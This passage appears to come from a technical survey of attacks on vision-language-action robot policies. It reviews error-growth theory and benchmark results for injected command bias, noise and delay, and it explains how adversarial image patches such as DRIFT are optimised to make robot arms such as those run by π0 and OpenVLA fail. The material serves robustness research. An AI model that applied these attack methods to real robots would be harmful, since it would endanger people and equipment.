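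The more slowly errors shrink, the longer the chunk must be. The required length is proportional to 1 / log(1/ρ), where each step multiplies a disturbance by ρ. That expression is about 9.5 for ρ = 0.9 and about 99 for ρ = 0.99, and no finite chunk is long enough for ρ = 1. Zhang and colleagues expect the condition to hold for end-effector control because a low-level controller pulls the arm toward its target. Their argument is convincing for absolute targets, but with LIBERO's relative commands an offset persists, so ρ is close to 1.

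In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) make the weaker assumption that offsets don't grow by themselves. In their worst case, the policy responds to each millimetre of offset by moving a millimetre in the wrong direction, which doubles the error at every step and increases it 256-fold over eight steps. If the policy instead commits to an eight-step chunk, each of the eight wrong movements is based on the original offset, so the error grows only ninefold. For absolute position control, they find that the error grows roughly quadratically instead of exponentially.

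They dispute the common explanation that chunking helps because the policy makes fewer decisions. A policy that decides at every step, but from an image several steps old, has the same theoretical bound as one that uses chunking. In simulation, these delayed policies succeeded in 94.0% of episodes on 90 LIBERO tasks, against 89.2% with chunking and 68.9% for single-step policies. On a difficult task in the robomimic benchmark, the delayed policy succeeded in 51.6% of episodes, against 75.2% with chunking, so delay is not the whole explanation.

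Chunking postpones useful corrections as well as harmful ones, a drawback under attack that these theorems do not capture. The policy that removes a tenth of the offset at each step removes 57% over eight steps. If it instead plans that whole correction from one image every eight steps, the constant push of 1 mm per step adds 8 mm before each new image, and the error at replanning settles at 14 mm instead of 10 mm. With 25 steps between images, it settles at 27 mm. Even without attacks, very long chunks make the policy slow to react, so the best chunk length is often an intermediate one, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026).

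### Measuring the growth factor

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested whether errors die away as the chunking theory assumes. In 12 simulated manipulation tasks, he added a small random error, about as large as the policy's typical error, to the translation in one command. He then replayed the remaining commands unchanged and compared the run with an undisturbed one, repeating this from thousands of starting points per task. He counted an error as clearly shrinking or growing if it at least halved or doubled over 24 steps and the direction was statistically reliable. Depending on the test condition, the error clearly grew from 3% to 31% of the starting points and clearly shrank from at most 5.5%. The rest showed no clear change.

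Most of the growth came early. The median growth factors for different tasks were between 1.05 and 1.12 per step over eight steps, but between 1.006 and 1.026 per step over 24 steps. The 5% growth in the table above is therefore realistic for a fraction of a second, but these measurements give no reason to expect it to last for 100 steps.

When Goyal let the policy replan at every step, errors often stopped growing but still rarely shrank clearly. A policy that removed a tenth of the offset at each step would cut an error to 8% of its size in 24 steps, easily meeting his threshold for clear shrinkage. On this evidence, a growth factor near 1 is a better default than 0.9, and the effects of a small constant push could add up almost in full. Goyal's test may understate correction, though, because a policy might ignore a single small error but respond to an offset that had grown to several centimetres.

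### From theorems to attacks

Some researchers use the imitation bounds to explain why robot policies are sensitive to changed commands. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that π0 succeeded in only 52.4% of LIBERO episodes with command noise of 0.05 on the scale from −1 to 1. They suggest that a single mistake takes the policy outside its training data and errors then accumulate quadratically, whereas online learning would keep the growth linear.

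This may be part of the explanation, but the bounds don't establish it. The ε in Ross and Bagnell's theorem is the policy's own error rate in familiar situations, which injected noise does not change. If ε were instead the fraction of corrupted commands, the bound would be useless for an attack on more than 1% of the commands in a 100-step episode, because T²ε would exceed the highest possible cost. A simpler explanation, that the injected errors add up, may also be enough. Under LIBERO's scaling, 0.05 corresponds to 2.5 mm, and without any correction, independent errors of that typical size would add up to about 25 mm on each axis over 100 steps, which is well over a centimetre.

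The exponential results do not predict how a particular arm will behave either. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that difficult systems exist, using robots designed to be indistinguishable in the recordings, but the proof does not show how common such systems are. Their main theorem also does not cover many current VLAs, because these execute actions in chunks or use randomness that depends on the image.

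The definition of stability behind these theorems is more useful for judging attacks, because it applies to any sequence of disturbances, including one chosen by an adversary. If the robot and policy together are stable in this sense, with a shrinkage factor ρ and a constant C that allows for temporary growth, then altering every command by at most d can never move the arm farther off course than

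C × d / (1 − ρ)

With C = 1, d = 1 mm and ρ = 0.9, the limit is 10 mm, as in the table. This limit would be guaranteed against an attacker who alters commands, but not against one who alters images, because altered images change the policy's responses and therefore ρ. Goyal's measurements suggest that current policies rarely meet the condition.

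## Simulation experiments that change the command directly

The earliest adversarial experiments with directly altered commands described here date from 2019 and used simulated spacecraft and walking machines, not robot arms.

### Early attacks on reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, designed two attacks that add a perturbation δ to the agent's actions to make the total reward as low as possible. The myopic attack solves a separate problem at each step t:

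minimise R(s_t, a_t + δ_t) + Σ R(s_j, a_j) over all later steps j

subject to ‖δ_t‖ ≤ b

Here R is the reward, s the state, a the agent's own action and b a fixed budget for each step. The attacker takes later rewards into account but assumes that the agent's later actions will be undisturbed. The look-ahead attack chooses perturbations for a whole window of H steps at once:

minimise Σ R(s_j, a_j + δ_j) over the window + Σ R(s_j, a_j) over all later steps

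subject to ‖(δ_t, …, δ_t+H)‖ ≤ B

The budget B covers the whole window, so the attacker can perturb the actions slightly at some steps and heavily at others. To do this, the attacker needs the agent's network, a copy of its training environment and write access to its actions. The attack simulates the next H steps in the copy, computes a perturbation for each, and shrinks them all to fit the budget. It then applies the first one, subtracts its size from the budget and plans again.

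Neither attack uses the true reward. For agents that estimate the value of each action, the attacker pushes toward actions with lower estimated values. For agents that assign probabilities to actions, the attacker pushes toward low-probability actions, assuming these earn less reward.

Lee and colleagues compared the attacks mainly on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft with one control for vertical thrust and one for sideways thrust. They gave the myopic attack an equal share of the look-ahead attack's total budget, B/H, at every step. With a budget of 3 over five steps, only the look-ahead attack lowered the agent's reward. With a budget of 5, both attacks lowered it, but the look-ahead attack lowered it far more. This advantage shrank at larger budgets, where both attacks approached the most damage they could do. The look-ahead attack was also generally stronger on four simulated walking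 and running machines.

In one episode, the look-ahead attack stopped disturbing the sideways control after about 270 steps and concentrated on the vertical control. The spacecraft had already landed, but it took off again and hovered, wasting fuel until the episode ended.

These results suggest that an attacker gains by choosing when to act, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from good timing. In the published pseudocode, the simulated run continues with the agent's unperturbed actions, so the planned perturbations do not build on one another. The method also tends to use much of its budget early. If the planned perturbations are equally large and the budget limits the square root of their summed squares, the first step of a five-step window receives more than 40% of the budget. The random baseline spread its budget evenly over all steps. A fairer test of timing would also include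 bursts of the same size at random moments.

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, used an adversary to train agents instead of attacking finished ones. In one version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α, which resembles an occasional shove. In the other, the adversary interferes at every step:

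executed action = (1 − α) × agent's action + α × adversary's action

This resembles a steady force, such as extra weight. Tessler and colleagues set α to 0.1 and tested the trained agents with random substitute actions and altered masses. In most of their simulated tasks, these agents did better than ordinary ones, even without any disturbance. But agents trained with the replacement version did worse at balancing a pole, possibly because the adversary was too strong for them to learn the task. The method also requires practice in a simulator, which a policy trained only on recorded demonstrations does not get.

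### Bias and noise in robot commands

In *RobustVLA*, Guo and colleagues tested how command errors affect published VLAs and proposed a training method to counter them. They ran the models on LIBERO under 17 perturbations: five of the commands, six of the camera image, three of the instruction and three of the environment. The command perturbations were random or constant, not optimised to cause failure.

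| Perturbation | Change to each of the seven numbers | π0 success | OpenVLA success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Random value between −0.04 and 0.04 | 63.5% | 25.4% |
| Gaussian noise | Random value with standard deviation 0.3 | 31.4% | 7.4% |
| Constant bias | 0.03 added at every step | 23.0% | 11.8% |
| Random flips | 5% chance of replacement by an extreme value | 52.7% | 21.6% |
| Sudden spikes | 5% chance of a jump of size 1 | 51.7% | 22.2% |

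π0 succeeded in 96.0% of episodes without perturbation, 63.5% with uniform noise, and 23.0% with the constant bias. The two perturbations were similar in size, with a standard deviation of 0.023 for the noise and a bias of 0.03.

The bias does more harm because its errors add up in the running sum from the theory of error growth, while most of the uniform noise cancels. Under LIBERO's scaling, a bias of 0.03 moves the target by 1.5 mm along each axis and turns the hand by almost a degree around each axis at every step. Without correction, the gripper would be more than 10 mm off on each axis after seven steps and 150 mm off after 100. The uniform noise would typically cause an error of about 12 mm on each axis after 100 steps.

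The bias result is also evidence that the policy corrects errors. An arm that drifted by 150 mm on every axis could hardly complete a task, yet π0 still succeeded in almost a quarter of episodes. To hold the offset on one axis at 10 mm, the policy would have to remove about 15% of it at each step. The arm may cover only part of each commanded distance, so the true figure could be lower. Even so, the policy would be correcting much more than Goyal found after a single small error, perhaps because a policy responds more strongly to an offset that persists.

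The figures for Gaussian noise are harder to interpret because they are difficult to square with a separate test, in which Guo and colleagues increased the noise step by step. In that test, π0 succeeded 52.4% of the time at a noise level of 0.05 (2.5% of the command range) and never at 0.1 (5%). Guo and colleagues do not name the type of noise. If it had a mean of zero, total failure at 0.1 is hard to reconcile with π0's 31.4% success under Gaussian noise with a stated size of 0.3. A constant bias doesn't fit either, because a bias of 0.03 had already reduced success to 23.0%, well below the 52.4% at 0.05. The 0.3 may be a misprint for 0.03, which would make the Gaussian noise about as large as the bias. If 0.3 is correct, the noise was ten times as large. In either case, Gaussian noise did somewhat less harm than bias to π0 but more to OpenVLA, which succeeded 7.4% of the time under Gaussian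 noise and 11.8% under bias.

The definition of the spikes has a similar problem. As printed, it makes every spike positive, which would add an average push of up to 0.05 per step, more than the bias. But the formula also takes an absolute value, which would be unnecessary if all the random numbers were positive, so the spikes probably went in both directions. Each of the seven numbers in a command had a 5% chance of a spike, so about 30% of commands contained at least one.

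All five perturbations apply to the whole command, including the rotation and the gripper. A random flip can therefore open the gripper while the arm is carrying a bowl, an error separate from any in the direction or magnitude of the translation. Guo and colleagues do not report results for the translation alone.

They contrast the collapse of π0 with reinforcement learning, where they say noise levels of 0.1 or more are common, citing Tessler and colleagues. But 0.1 is on a different scale in Tessler's experiments, where it was either the probability of losing control for a step or the adversary's share of the executed action. If actions range from −1 to 1, a share of 0.1 can shift an action by up to 0.2. More importantly, those agents had trained against an adversary of that strength, while π0 had not. The contrast is therefore better evidence for the effect of training than for a general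 weakness of VLAs.

Other comparisons in the study fit the idea that errors accumulate. π0 resisted command errors less well on LIBERO-Long, where episodes last longer. It also withstood increasing noise better than π0-FAST, a related model that predicts tokens instead of continuous commands. The two models share a vision-language backbone, so the difference probably comes from how they produce commands.

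### Noise, delay and lost commands

*LIBERO-MOR* is more recent, covers more models and includes errors of timing. Chen and colleagues ran 93,800 episodes with seven models. For each model, they tested 22 perturbations at three strengths on 40 tasks, with five starting conditions per task, and added 200 undisturbed episodes for comparison. They report the share of undisturbed success that each model retained:

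retained performance = success rate under perturbation / undisturbed success rate

On average, the models retained 60.8% under command perturbations, 55.4% under visual ones and 54.0% when the measured positions of the arm's joints and hand were perturbed. Among the command perturbations, they retained about 65% under zero-mean noise, 70.2% when commands were dropped and 47.7% when commands were delayed. Every model lost more from delayed commands than from dropped ones.

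A dropped command is a magnitude error. The arm stands still for a twentieth of a second and then continues from the same place, and the policy's next image shows the arm's current position. If one command in five is lost, a movement that normally takes 120 steps takes about 150, well below the benchmark's limit of 220.

Delay disrupts feedback because it can make the policy correct the same error twice. Suppose the gripper is 20 mm off target and the policy plans ten equal steps to correct this. With a delay of five steps, the arm has made only half of the correction when the next image arrives. The image shows 10 mm remaining, so the policy plans another 10 mm of movement, although the commands still waiting already cover that distance. The gripper then overshoots by as much as 10 mm, about the tolerance assumed earlier for a grasp, before turning back. The fingers also close a quarter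 of a second late. Every command was correct when the policy issued it, so comparing the policy's outputs for the same image with and without the delay would reveal no error.

The results for π0.5, which succeeded in 97.0% of undisturbed episodes, show how differently these errors grow with strength:

| Perturbation and its three strengths | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command noise (standard deviation 0.01, 0.05, 0.1) | 73.0% | 73.5% | 68.5% |
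| Dropped commands (5, 10, 20%) | 73.5% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| Command delay (1, 3, 5 steps) | 72.5% | 63.5% | 35.0% |
| Noise in the sensed hand position (1, 3, 5 cm) | 68.5% | 48.0% | 31.0% |
| Motion blur (5, 9, 15 pixels) | 65.0% | 34.5% | 0.5% |

Command noise of 0.01 moves the target by only about half a millimetre per axis, yet it coincides with a drop in success of 24 percentage points. Light image compression lowers success by a similar amount, 22.5 points. One irrelevant object on the table lowers success to 75.5%, but five such objects leave it at 93.0%. Other models show similar losses. Light compression, for example, lowers the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, the improved version of OpenVLA, from 92.5% to 70.0%. These losses depend so little on the perturbation that they probably have a common cause in the test set-up.

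If so, the retained-performance figures overstate the harm from mild errors, and the change from mild to strong settings is more informative. Between these settings, π0.5 loses 37.5 points under delay, 4.5 under command noise and 1 under dropped commands. Each figure in the table comes from 200 episodes and has a standard error of about 3 points, so the last two losses could be due to chance.

The noise result is also evidence that the policy corrects errors. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, or 5 mm, would typically add up to 50 mm on each axis after 100 steps if the policy ignored them. π0.5 completed more than two thirds of its tasks under this noise, which would be very unlikely without feedback.

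### The dispute over the most fragile channel

Guo and colleagues call actions "the most fragile modality", but Chen and colleagues found that commands were not the weakest channel for any of their seven models. The table shows the average share of their undisturbed success rate that models kept in each study. The figures for π0 are calculated from Guo and colleagues' results for individual perturbations.

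| Perturbed channel | π0 (Guo and colleagues) | Seven models (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | 46% | 60.8% |
| Camera image | 65% | 55.4% |
| Body sensing | Not tested | 54.0% |
| Instruction | 84% | 56.4% |
| Environment | 78% | 73.8% |

Much of the conflict comes from which errors each study tested. Guo's command tests include a constant bias, random flips and spikes, while Chen's contain zero-mean noise, delay and dropped commands. The constant bias was the most damaging command error for π0, and *LIBERO-MOR* does not test it. Under uniform noise, π0 succeeded in 63.5% of episodes, slightly above its average of 62.6% for the six camera perturbations, so commands would no longer be the more fragile channel if uniform noise were the only command error considered.

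The camera tests differ just as much, even when they have the same name. Guo's motion blur smooths the image over a five-pixel window, and π0 still succeeds in 93.7% of episodes. Chen's strongest version blurs it over 15 pixels, and π0.5 almost never succeeds. Chen also covers up to 40% of the image, which on average was the most damaging of the 22 perturbations.

To compare channels, Guo and colleagues express noise as a percentage of the largest value each channel allows. This puts the channels on the same scale but does not make the errors equally severe. A 5% error in a command can move the arm's target by 5 mm at every step, while a 5% change in pixel brightness may leave every object easy to recognise. The percentage also does not reflect how likely an error is or how hard it would be for an attacker to produce.

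Averaging over strengths also affects the ranking. At Chen's mildest settings, π0.5's average success is 73.0% under command errors and 70.7% under visual ones. At the strongest settings, the averages are 58.7% and 40.9%. How much better π0.5 appears to handle command errors therefore depends mostly on how severe the strongest visual tests are. The averages also depend on how external force is classified. Guo and colleagues count a 200-newton push on the robot as an environmental perturbation, and π0's success falls to 37.1% under it. Without this push, π0's average under environmental perturbations would rise from 74.8% to 93.7%.

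Differences between models explain part of the conflict, but probably not the largest gap. At a noise level of 0.1, Guo and colleagues report no successes for π0, while Chen and colleagues report a 68.5% success rate for its successor, π0.5. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tested both models under the same simulated mechanical faults. On average, π0.5 succeeded in 49.1% of episodes and π0 in 41.7%. If this difference is typical, most of the gap at 0.1 must come from the type of noise or other details of the tests.

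Neither ranking should therefore guide decisions about which channel to protect. There is better evidence that some kinds of command perturbation do more harm than others. A persistent bias did much more harm to π0 than uniform noise of similar size, and delay did more harm than dropped commands in all seven of Chen's models.

### From an injected error to an attack

Injecting errors directly into commands shows how a policy responds to a known error, but not whether real faults or attacks would produce errors of that kind. Lee, Baek and colleagues built the RoboStress benchmark to address this problem for mechanical faults. They argue that adding noise to hand commands doesn't capture how real errors depend on the arm's pose and recent motion, or how faults in different joints affect the hand differently. RoboStress therefore simulates friction, gear looseness, flexibility and faulty gravity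 compensation at each joint.

Across seven combinations of these faults, π0.5's average success on LIBERO fell from 97.0% to 49.1%. Success ranged from 83.4% when gear looseness grew during the episode to 29.5% with wear in all joints. When the faults were tested one at a time on π0, faulty gravity compensation did the most harm, with 21.1% success, compared with 74.1% for flexible joints. An error in gravity compensation acts like a constant bias, pushing the arm in much the same direction as long as its pose changes little. The comparison between faults is only suggestive, because the researchers chose the strength of each one.

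They also compared simulated errors with those of a physical arm carrying a bowl with 1 kg of weights. The arm deviated more from its unloaded path after grasping the bowl. The joint-level simulation reproduced this increase and matched the measured deviation better than Gaussian noise did. However, the researchers had tuned the joint-level model to these measurements but taken the noise level from Guo's evaluation. The comparison shows that noise of constant size misses the effect of picking something up, but it does not show how well the joint-level model would predict deviation with a different load or arm.

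Physical realism matters less when an attacker has write access to the commands, because the attacker can add any error the controller accepts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in robots that use large AI models, describes an attack on the connection between a robot vacuum cleaner and the language model that directs it, in which the attacker replaced safe outputs with unsafe motor commands. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), an analysis of threats to robots directed by language models, also considers an attacker who records valid commands on a wireless link and replays them later. The closest equivalent to replay in the simulation tests is delay, but a replayed command can come from a much earlier part of the task, when the arm was somewhere else.

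An attacker could probably do more harm than the VLA tests suggest by choosing the direction in which the grasp has least room for error and acting just before the fingers close. Guo's bias, by contrast, has the same sign on all axes throughout the episode, whatever the task. Lee and colleagues' look-ahead attack illustrates why it helps to choose both the moment and the control to disturb, but they did not test it on an arm. None of these experiments turned the translation by a fixed angle while keeping its length, so they give no separate failure rate for direction errors.

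An attacker who can alter only the camera image may be unable to produce the injected errors. To impose a constant bias of 0.03, the attacker would need a new image change at every replanning step that shifts all the commands in the chunk by the same amount. The 23.0% success rate under bias is therefore evidence of how such an error would affect π0, but not that a camera attack could cause it.

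## Simulated attacks through the camera image

An attacker who can change only the camera image must find a pattern of pixels that makes the policy compute a wrong command. Researchers search for such patterns with the same mathematics that trains a neural network, but they adjust the image instead of the network.

### How researchers optimise a patch

The search starts with a small square of random pixels pasted onto recorded camera images. The policy turns each patched image into a command, and a loss compares that command with the recorded one. The attacker calculates how a slight change to each pixel would change the loss, shifts every pixel a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this on other images, often thousands of times. Wang and colleagues also rotate and skew the patch at random during the search so that it doesn't depend on one viewing angle.

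The finished patch is the same in every frame, so it has to cause errors across many arm positions. The search uses only recorded frames, so it selects for large errors whether or not they would add up over an episode, and it doesn't account for how the policy behaves once the arm has left the demonstrated path.

OpenVLA's binned output complicates the calculation because the robot executes only the most probable of 256 bins. Slightly altering a pixel usually doesn't change which bin is most probable, so the optimiser has no gradient to follow. In one of their attacks, Wang and colleagues replace the choice with an average of all the bins, weighted by probability. This average changes smoothly with the pixels, but the arm still executes the most probable bin. If the model gives a 60% probability to a bin at 0 and 40% to a bin at 1, the average is 0.4, but the arm receives 0.

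### Four objectives

Wang and colleagues compare three objectives of their own with a baseline borrowed from attacks on image classifiers.

| Attack | What the optimiser rewards |
|---|---|
| Misclassification (baseline) | A low probability for the recorded token |
| Action discrepancy | An average output near the limit farther from the recorded value |
| Position-aware | A movement that points away from the recorded one and is far from it |
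| Targeted | A high probability for a token the attacker chose, usually the one for zero |

The action discrepancy attack aims to reverse the direction of a movement as well as increase its size. If the limits on an axis are symmetric, the limit farther from the recorded value is on the other side of zero. For a recorded step of (3, 0, 4) mm with limits of ±10 mm, the attack aims for −10 mm on both x and z, and for either limit on y. That would turn the movement by 144 degrees and more than triple its length. Whatever the recorded step, a fully successful attack on all three axes would turn it by at least 125 degrees. The position-aware loss also favours a reversal, but gives little extra reward for making the reversed movement longer.

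Wang and colleagues tested four versions of OpenVLA, one fine-tuned for each LIBERO suite. They ran 500 episodes per suite, 50 for each of its ten tasks. The patch covered 5% of the image and was placed where it hid neither the robot nor the objects. Without a patch, the models failed in 23.5% of episodes on average, ranging from 11.6% on the object suite to 46.3% on LIBERO-Long.

They made one set of patches using LIBERO-Long recordings and the version of OpenVLA trained on that suite. They made the other set using the original OpenVLA and BridgeData V2, a collection of 60,096 recordings of physical robots. They label the second set "physical", but tested both sets in simulation.

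### Larger errors without more failures

The table shows the results for attacks on x, y and z together. The 79% comes from *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which restates Wang and colleagues' results as success rates.

| Objective | NAD, simulation data | Failure rate | NAD, real-robot data | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 11.4% | 99.5% | 23.8% | 79% |
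| Position-aware | 14.5% | 89.7% | 26.9% | 70.7% |
| Action discrepancy | 17.9% | 100% | 27.7% | 100% |

A larger measured deviation did not reliably mean more failures. In both sets, the position-aware patch caused the fewest failures of the three, even though its loss was designed specifically to bend the arm's path and its NAD was higher than the misclassification patch's. With real-robot data, its NAD was within a point of the action discrepancy patch's, but its failure rate was 29 points lower.

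The mismatch may arise partly because the two measures were taken in different situations. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher NAD of the second set to the greater variety of real-robot recordings, which implies that they measured it on those recordings. The failure rates come from other versions of the model processing simulated images, where the same patch may produce different errors. The two measures match best for the first set of patches on LIBERO-Long, but the three failure rates there (100%, 96.8% and 100%) vary too little to show any relationship with NAD.

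Chance may also affect the failure rates. Wang and colleagues report how much these rates vary between tasks, but not between patches optimised separately for the same objective. Their supplementary test hints that variation between patches matters. They tried four pairs of weights, each adding up to 1, for the direction and distance terms of the position-aware loss. The average failure rate was 86.5% with a direction weight of 0.2, around 90% with 0.4 or 0.6, and 93.4% with 0.8.

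Wang and colleagues used the last of these settings in their main experiment, but there the same weights produced 89.7% instead of 93.4%. They don't explain this 3.7-point gap, which is more than half the range of results in the weight test. The test also never removes either term, so it cannot show how much direction alone contributes.

The gap between the three objectives largely disappears when the attacker has less data. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues optimised them on only the first 10 to 40 frames of an episode, with far fewer iterations than in the original experiments. With 40 frames, average attack success across the four suites was 56.5% for action discrepancy, 55.1% for the position-aware attack and 54.8% for the targeted attack. Their own attack reached 80.7%. It rewards a sharp bend in the path, but it also draws the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction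 and places the patch where the model's attention is strongest. The bend may therefore account for only part of the improvement.

In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the size of the errors explains failure. They attacked OpenVLA-OFT with EDPA, an existing patch attack that disturbs the features a model extracts from the image. They removed the patch two seconds after it began to affect the commands and let the policy continue with clean images. In comparison runs without the patch, they added random errors to the commands, matching the average size of the errors the patch had caused.

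On LIBERO-Long, the policy could still complete the task in 36.2% of episodes after the patch and in 89.9% after the random errors. Random errors might do little harm because they cancel out, so Wu and colleagues also added errors of the same size that pointed in one random direction throughout each episode. The policy recovered in 87.0% of those episodes. Neither the size of the errors nor their persistence in one direction explains most of the patch's damage.

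Wu and colleagues do not identify the cause, but the theory of error growth suggests one. In the comparison runs, the policy still saw clean images and could correct errors as they occurred, whereas the patch corrupted the corrections too. The direction of the error probably matters as well, because a random error spreads over all seven numbers in the command, while an attack may concentrate on the ones the task depends on.

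The position of a patch in the scene can matter as much as its objective. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) optimised patches to maximise the squared action distance. On OpenVLA, a patch on the robot's arm made every episode fail, while one that resembled an object in the scene made 75.4% fail. They report no results for a random patch on the arm, so some of this difference may come from covering part of the robot. They also limited episodes to 200 steps. Other studies allow 520 on LIBERO-Long, so some failures on that suite may be ordinary timeouts.

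### Holding one number at zero

In the main targeted experiment, Wang and colleagues tried to hold individual numbers in the command at zero. The table shows the average failure rate across the four suites.

| Number held at zero | Patches from simulation data | Patches from real-robot data |
|---|---|---|
| x | 99.5% | 68.7% |
| y | 99.8% | 84.2% |
| z | 99.3% | 51.0% |
| Rotation about x | 67.6% | 58.6% |
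| Rotation about y | 98.2% | 68.8% |
| Rotation about z | 93.2% | 51.2% |
| Gripper | 87.4% | 88.6% |
| x, y and z together | 100% | 86.6% |

Zero translation stalls the arm. Because the commands are relative, an arm that receives zero along x stays at its starting x position and cannot reach an object at a different x. When all three translations are zero, the error is purely one of magnitude, and the hand stays in one position until the episode reaches the step limit. Zeroing a single axis also changes the direction. Without its x component, a step of (3, 0, 4) mm becomes (0, 0, 4) mm, which is a fifth shorter and 37 degrees off course.

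Among the patches from simulation data, the one aimed at rotation about x did the least harm. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the axis being redundant. A gripper that comes down on a bowl from above may not need to rotate about x. In that case the correct command is close to zero, and setting it to zero changes almost nothing.

Redundancy is only part of the explanation, though. Wang and colleagues' example task, picking up a bowl from a ramekin, comes from the spatial suite, yet the same attack caused failure in 94.0% of episodes across that suite, compared with 37.4% on the object suite. They also describe all three rotations as redundant in the example task, but attacks on the other two caused failure in more than 90% of episodes overall. If holding a rotation at zero is harmless, the patches must have caused these failures by changing the other numbers in the command, which the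 targeted loss does not constrain.

The patches from real-robot data fit the explanation less well, because attacks on z and on rotation about z did less harm than the attack on rotation about x. An arm must move vertically to lower its gripper to an object. Since 49% of episodes still succeeded with the patch aimed at z, that patch cannot have kept z at zero in those episodes.

Results for targets other than zero confirm that the attacker had only loose control over the robot's commands. In the supplement by Wang and colleagues, patches made from simulation data to push the x command to 0.5 or −0.5 caused failure rates of 82.5% and 87.8%. Targets of 1 and −1, the extremes, led to lower rates of 78.4% and 74.2%, perhaps because the optimiser ended about twice as far from them. Even a command of 0.5 would shift the arm's target by roughly 25 mm at every step. If the patches had imposed that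 command throughout, few episodes would have succeeded, but more than one in ten did.

### Attacking flow-matching policies

Flow-matching policies at first seemed much harder to attack. Guo and colleagues had found π0 considerably more robust than OpenVLA to many perturbations, and patches designed for OpenVLA had little effect on it. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, overcame this resistance with a patch over the gripper that covers about 2% of the wrist camera's image. They separately optimised three such patches on 696 images from the spatial suite and tested them on all four suites, with 100 episodes per suite.

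They measure attack success as the share of the undisturbed success rate that the attack removes. The NAD figures compare the command under attack with the one the same policy would produce from the unpatched image.

| Patch | Attack success on π0 | NAD | Attack success on π0.5 | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.7% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Action discrepancy | 13.2% | 4.3% | 30.5% | 3.9% |
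| EDPA | 25.3% | 5.4% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| DRIFT | 99.8% | 8.5% | 99.3% | 20.0% |

On π0.5, every patch was 64 pixels wide and covered about 8% of the image. On the other model, the EDPA patch was also this size, but the rest were 32 pixels wide.

Of the ten velocities that turn noise into commands, DRIFT makes the first as wrong as possible by maximising

‖v(noise, patched image) − v(noise, clean image)‖²

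The patch remains visible during all ten steps. Only the optimisation concentrates on the first.

To see what happens to an early error, Tae and Lee gave the network the patched image at one step and the clean image at every other. The difference in velocity shrank at first, but later grew about threefold, although the image was clean by then. The error survives because each velocity also depends on the current block of numbers. If the attack has shifted the block by e, the next shift is

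next e = e + 0.1 × [v(block + e, image) − v(block, image)]

The shift shrinks when the velocities bring the two blocks together and grows when the velocities drive them apart. Position errors grow over an episode in a similar way, but this shift changes while the network computes a single action chunk, before the arm has moved. Tae and Lee do not establish why the shift first shrinks and then grows. One possibility is that the blocks are mostly noise at first and later settle into different movements, which the network then completes. The threefold growth refers to velocities, so the final commands are not necessarily three times as wrong.

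Patches optimised against any one of the first six steps, not just the first, made nearly every task fail, while those optimised against one of the last four had almost no effect. Tae and Lee chose the first step because attacking it takes the least computation and leaves the most steps for an error to develop.

Attacking several steps at once made the patch weaker. Average attack success was 99.8% when the optimiser considered only the first step, 77.5% for the first three and 79.7% for the first five. Tae and Lee attribute the decline to conflicting gradients. Brightening a pixel might increase the velocity error at one step but reduce it at another, so the two effects partly cancel when the optimiser adds them. The gradients for the first and last steps had a cosine similarity of about −0.35, so they pointed in partly opposite directions.

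A further experiment supports this explanation. Tae and Lee removed the conflicting part of each gradient before adding the gradients together, which raised attack success from 92% to 100% for three steps and from 77% to 100% for five. For all ten steps, it rose only from 14.9% to 30.9%. However, cancellation cannot fully explain the weaker attacks, because the gradients for the first three steps kept 94% of their combined length when added. The optimiser also uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so the conflict can weaken the patch only by changing which pixels become brighter or darker, not by making the changes smaller.

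The gripper closing too early helps explain how an attack with a NAD of 8.5% can ruin almost every episode. In five episodes that Tae and Lee examined, the patched policy closed the gripper after an average of 3.8 steps, compared with about 46 for the undisturbed policy. The arm then travelled 40.6 cm on average but came no closer than 18.6 cm to the object. If NAD covers all seven numbers in a command, switching the gripper from fully open to fully closed adds at most 14.3 percentage points to the NAD of a single command. It adds nothing at later steps if the clean policy would also keep the gripper closed. A brief error in the gripper command can therefore spoil the grasp while barely raising the average NAD.

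NAD ranked the four patches on each model in the same order as attack success, unlike in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. This may be because Tae and Lee measured NAD during the episodes they scored. The two measures were still far from proportional. On π0, DRIFT's NAD was a little more than twice that of a random patch, but its attack success was 27 times as high.

Their repeated optimisations also show how much an attack's success can depend on chance. On π0.5 and the spatial suite, the action discrepancy attack averaged 34.7% success across three patches, with a standard deviation of 46.2 points, so one patch worked in most episodes and the other two in very few. If attacks on OpenVLA vary anywhere near as much, comparing one patch per objective cannot establish how the objectives rank.

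DRIFT's success rate also rises abruptly when its patch is allowed to change more. Tae and Lee started from a plain grey patch and limited how far each pixel could depart from that grey. With limits of up to 5% of the full brightness range, the attack succeeded at most 8.2% of the time. With a 10% limit, it succeeded 97% of the time.

### Small changes to the whole image

An attacker can change the pixels in a patch freely, but the patch covers little of the image. *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes the whole image by at most one to three brightness levels out of 255 and computes a new change at every replanning step. The attacker needs the model's internals and continuous access to the camera feed, but can adapt each change to wherever the arm has moved.

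They compared two objectives on π0.5. One maximises only endpoint displacement, where "endpoint" means the end of the flow computation, not the place where the arm stops. This displacement is roughly the average action distance over the five commands the arm executes before replanning. The other objective also rewards differences in velocity at every flow step. The table shows the extra failures on their main task, in percentage points.

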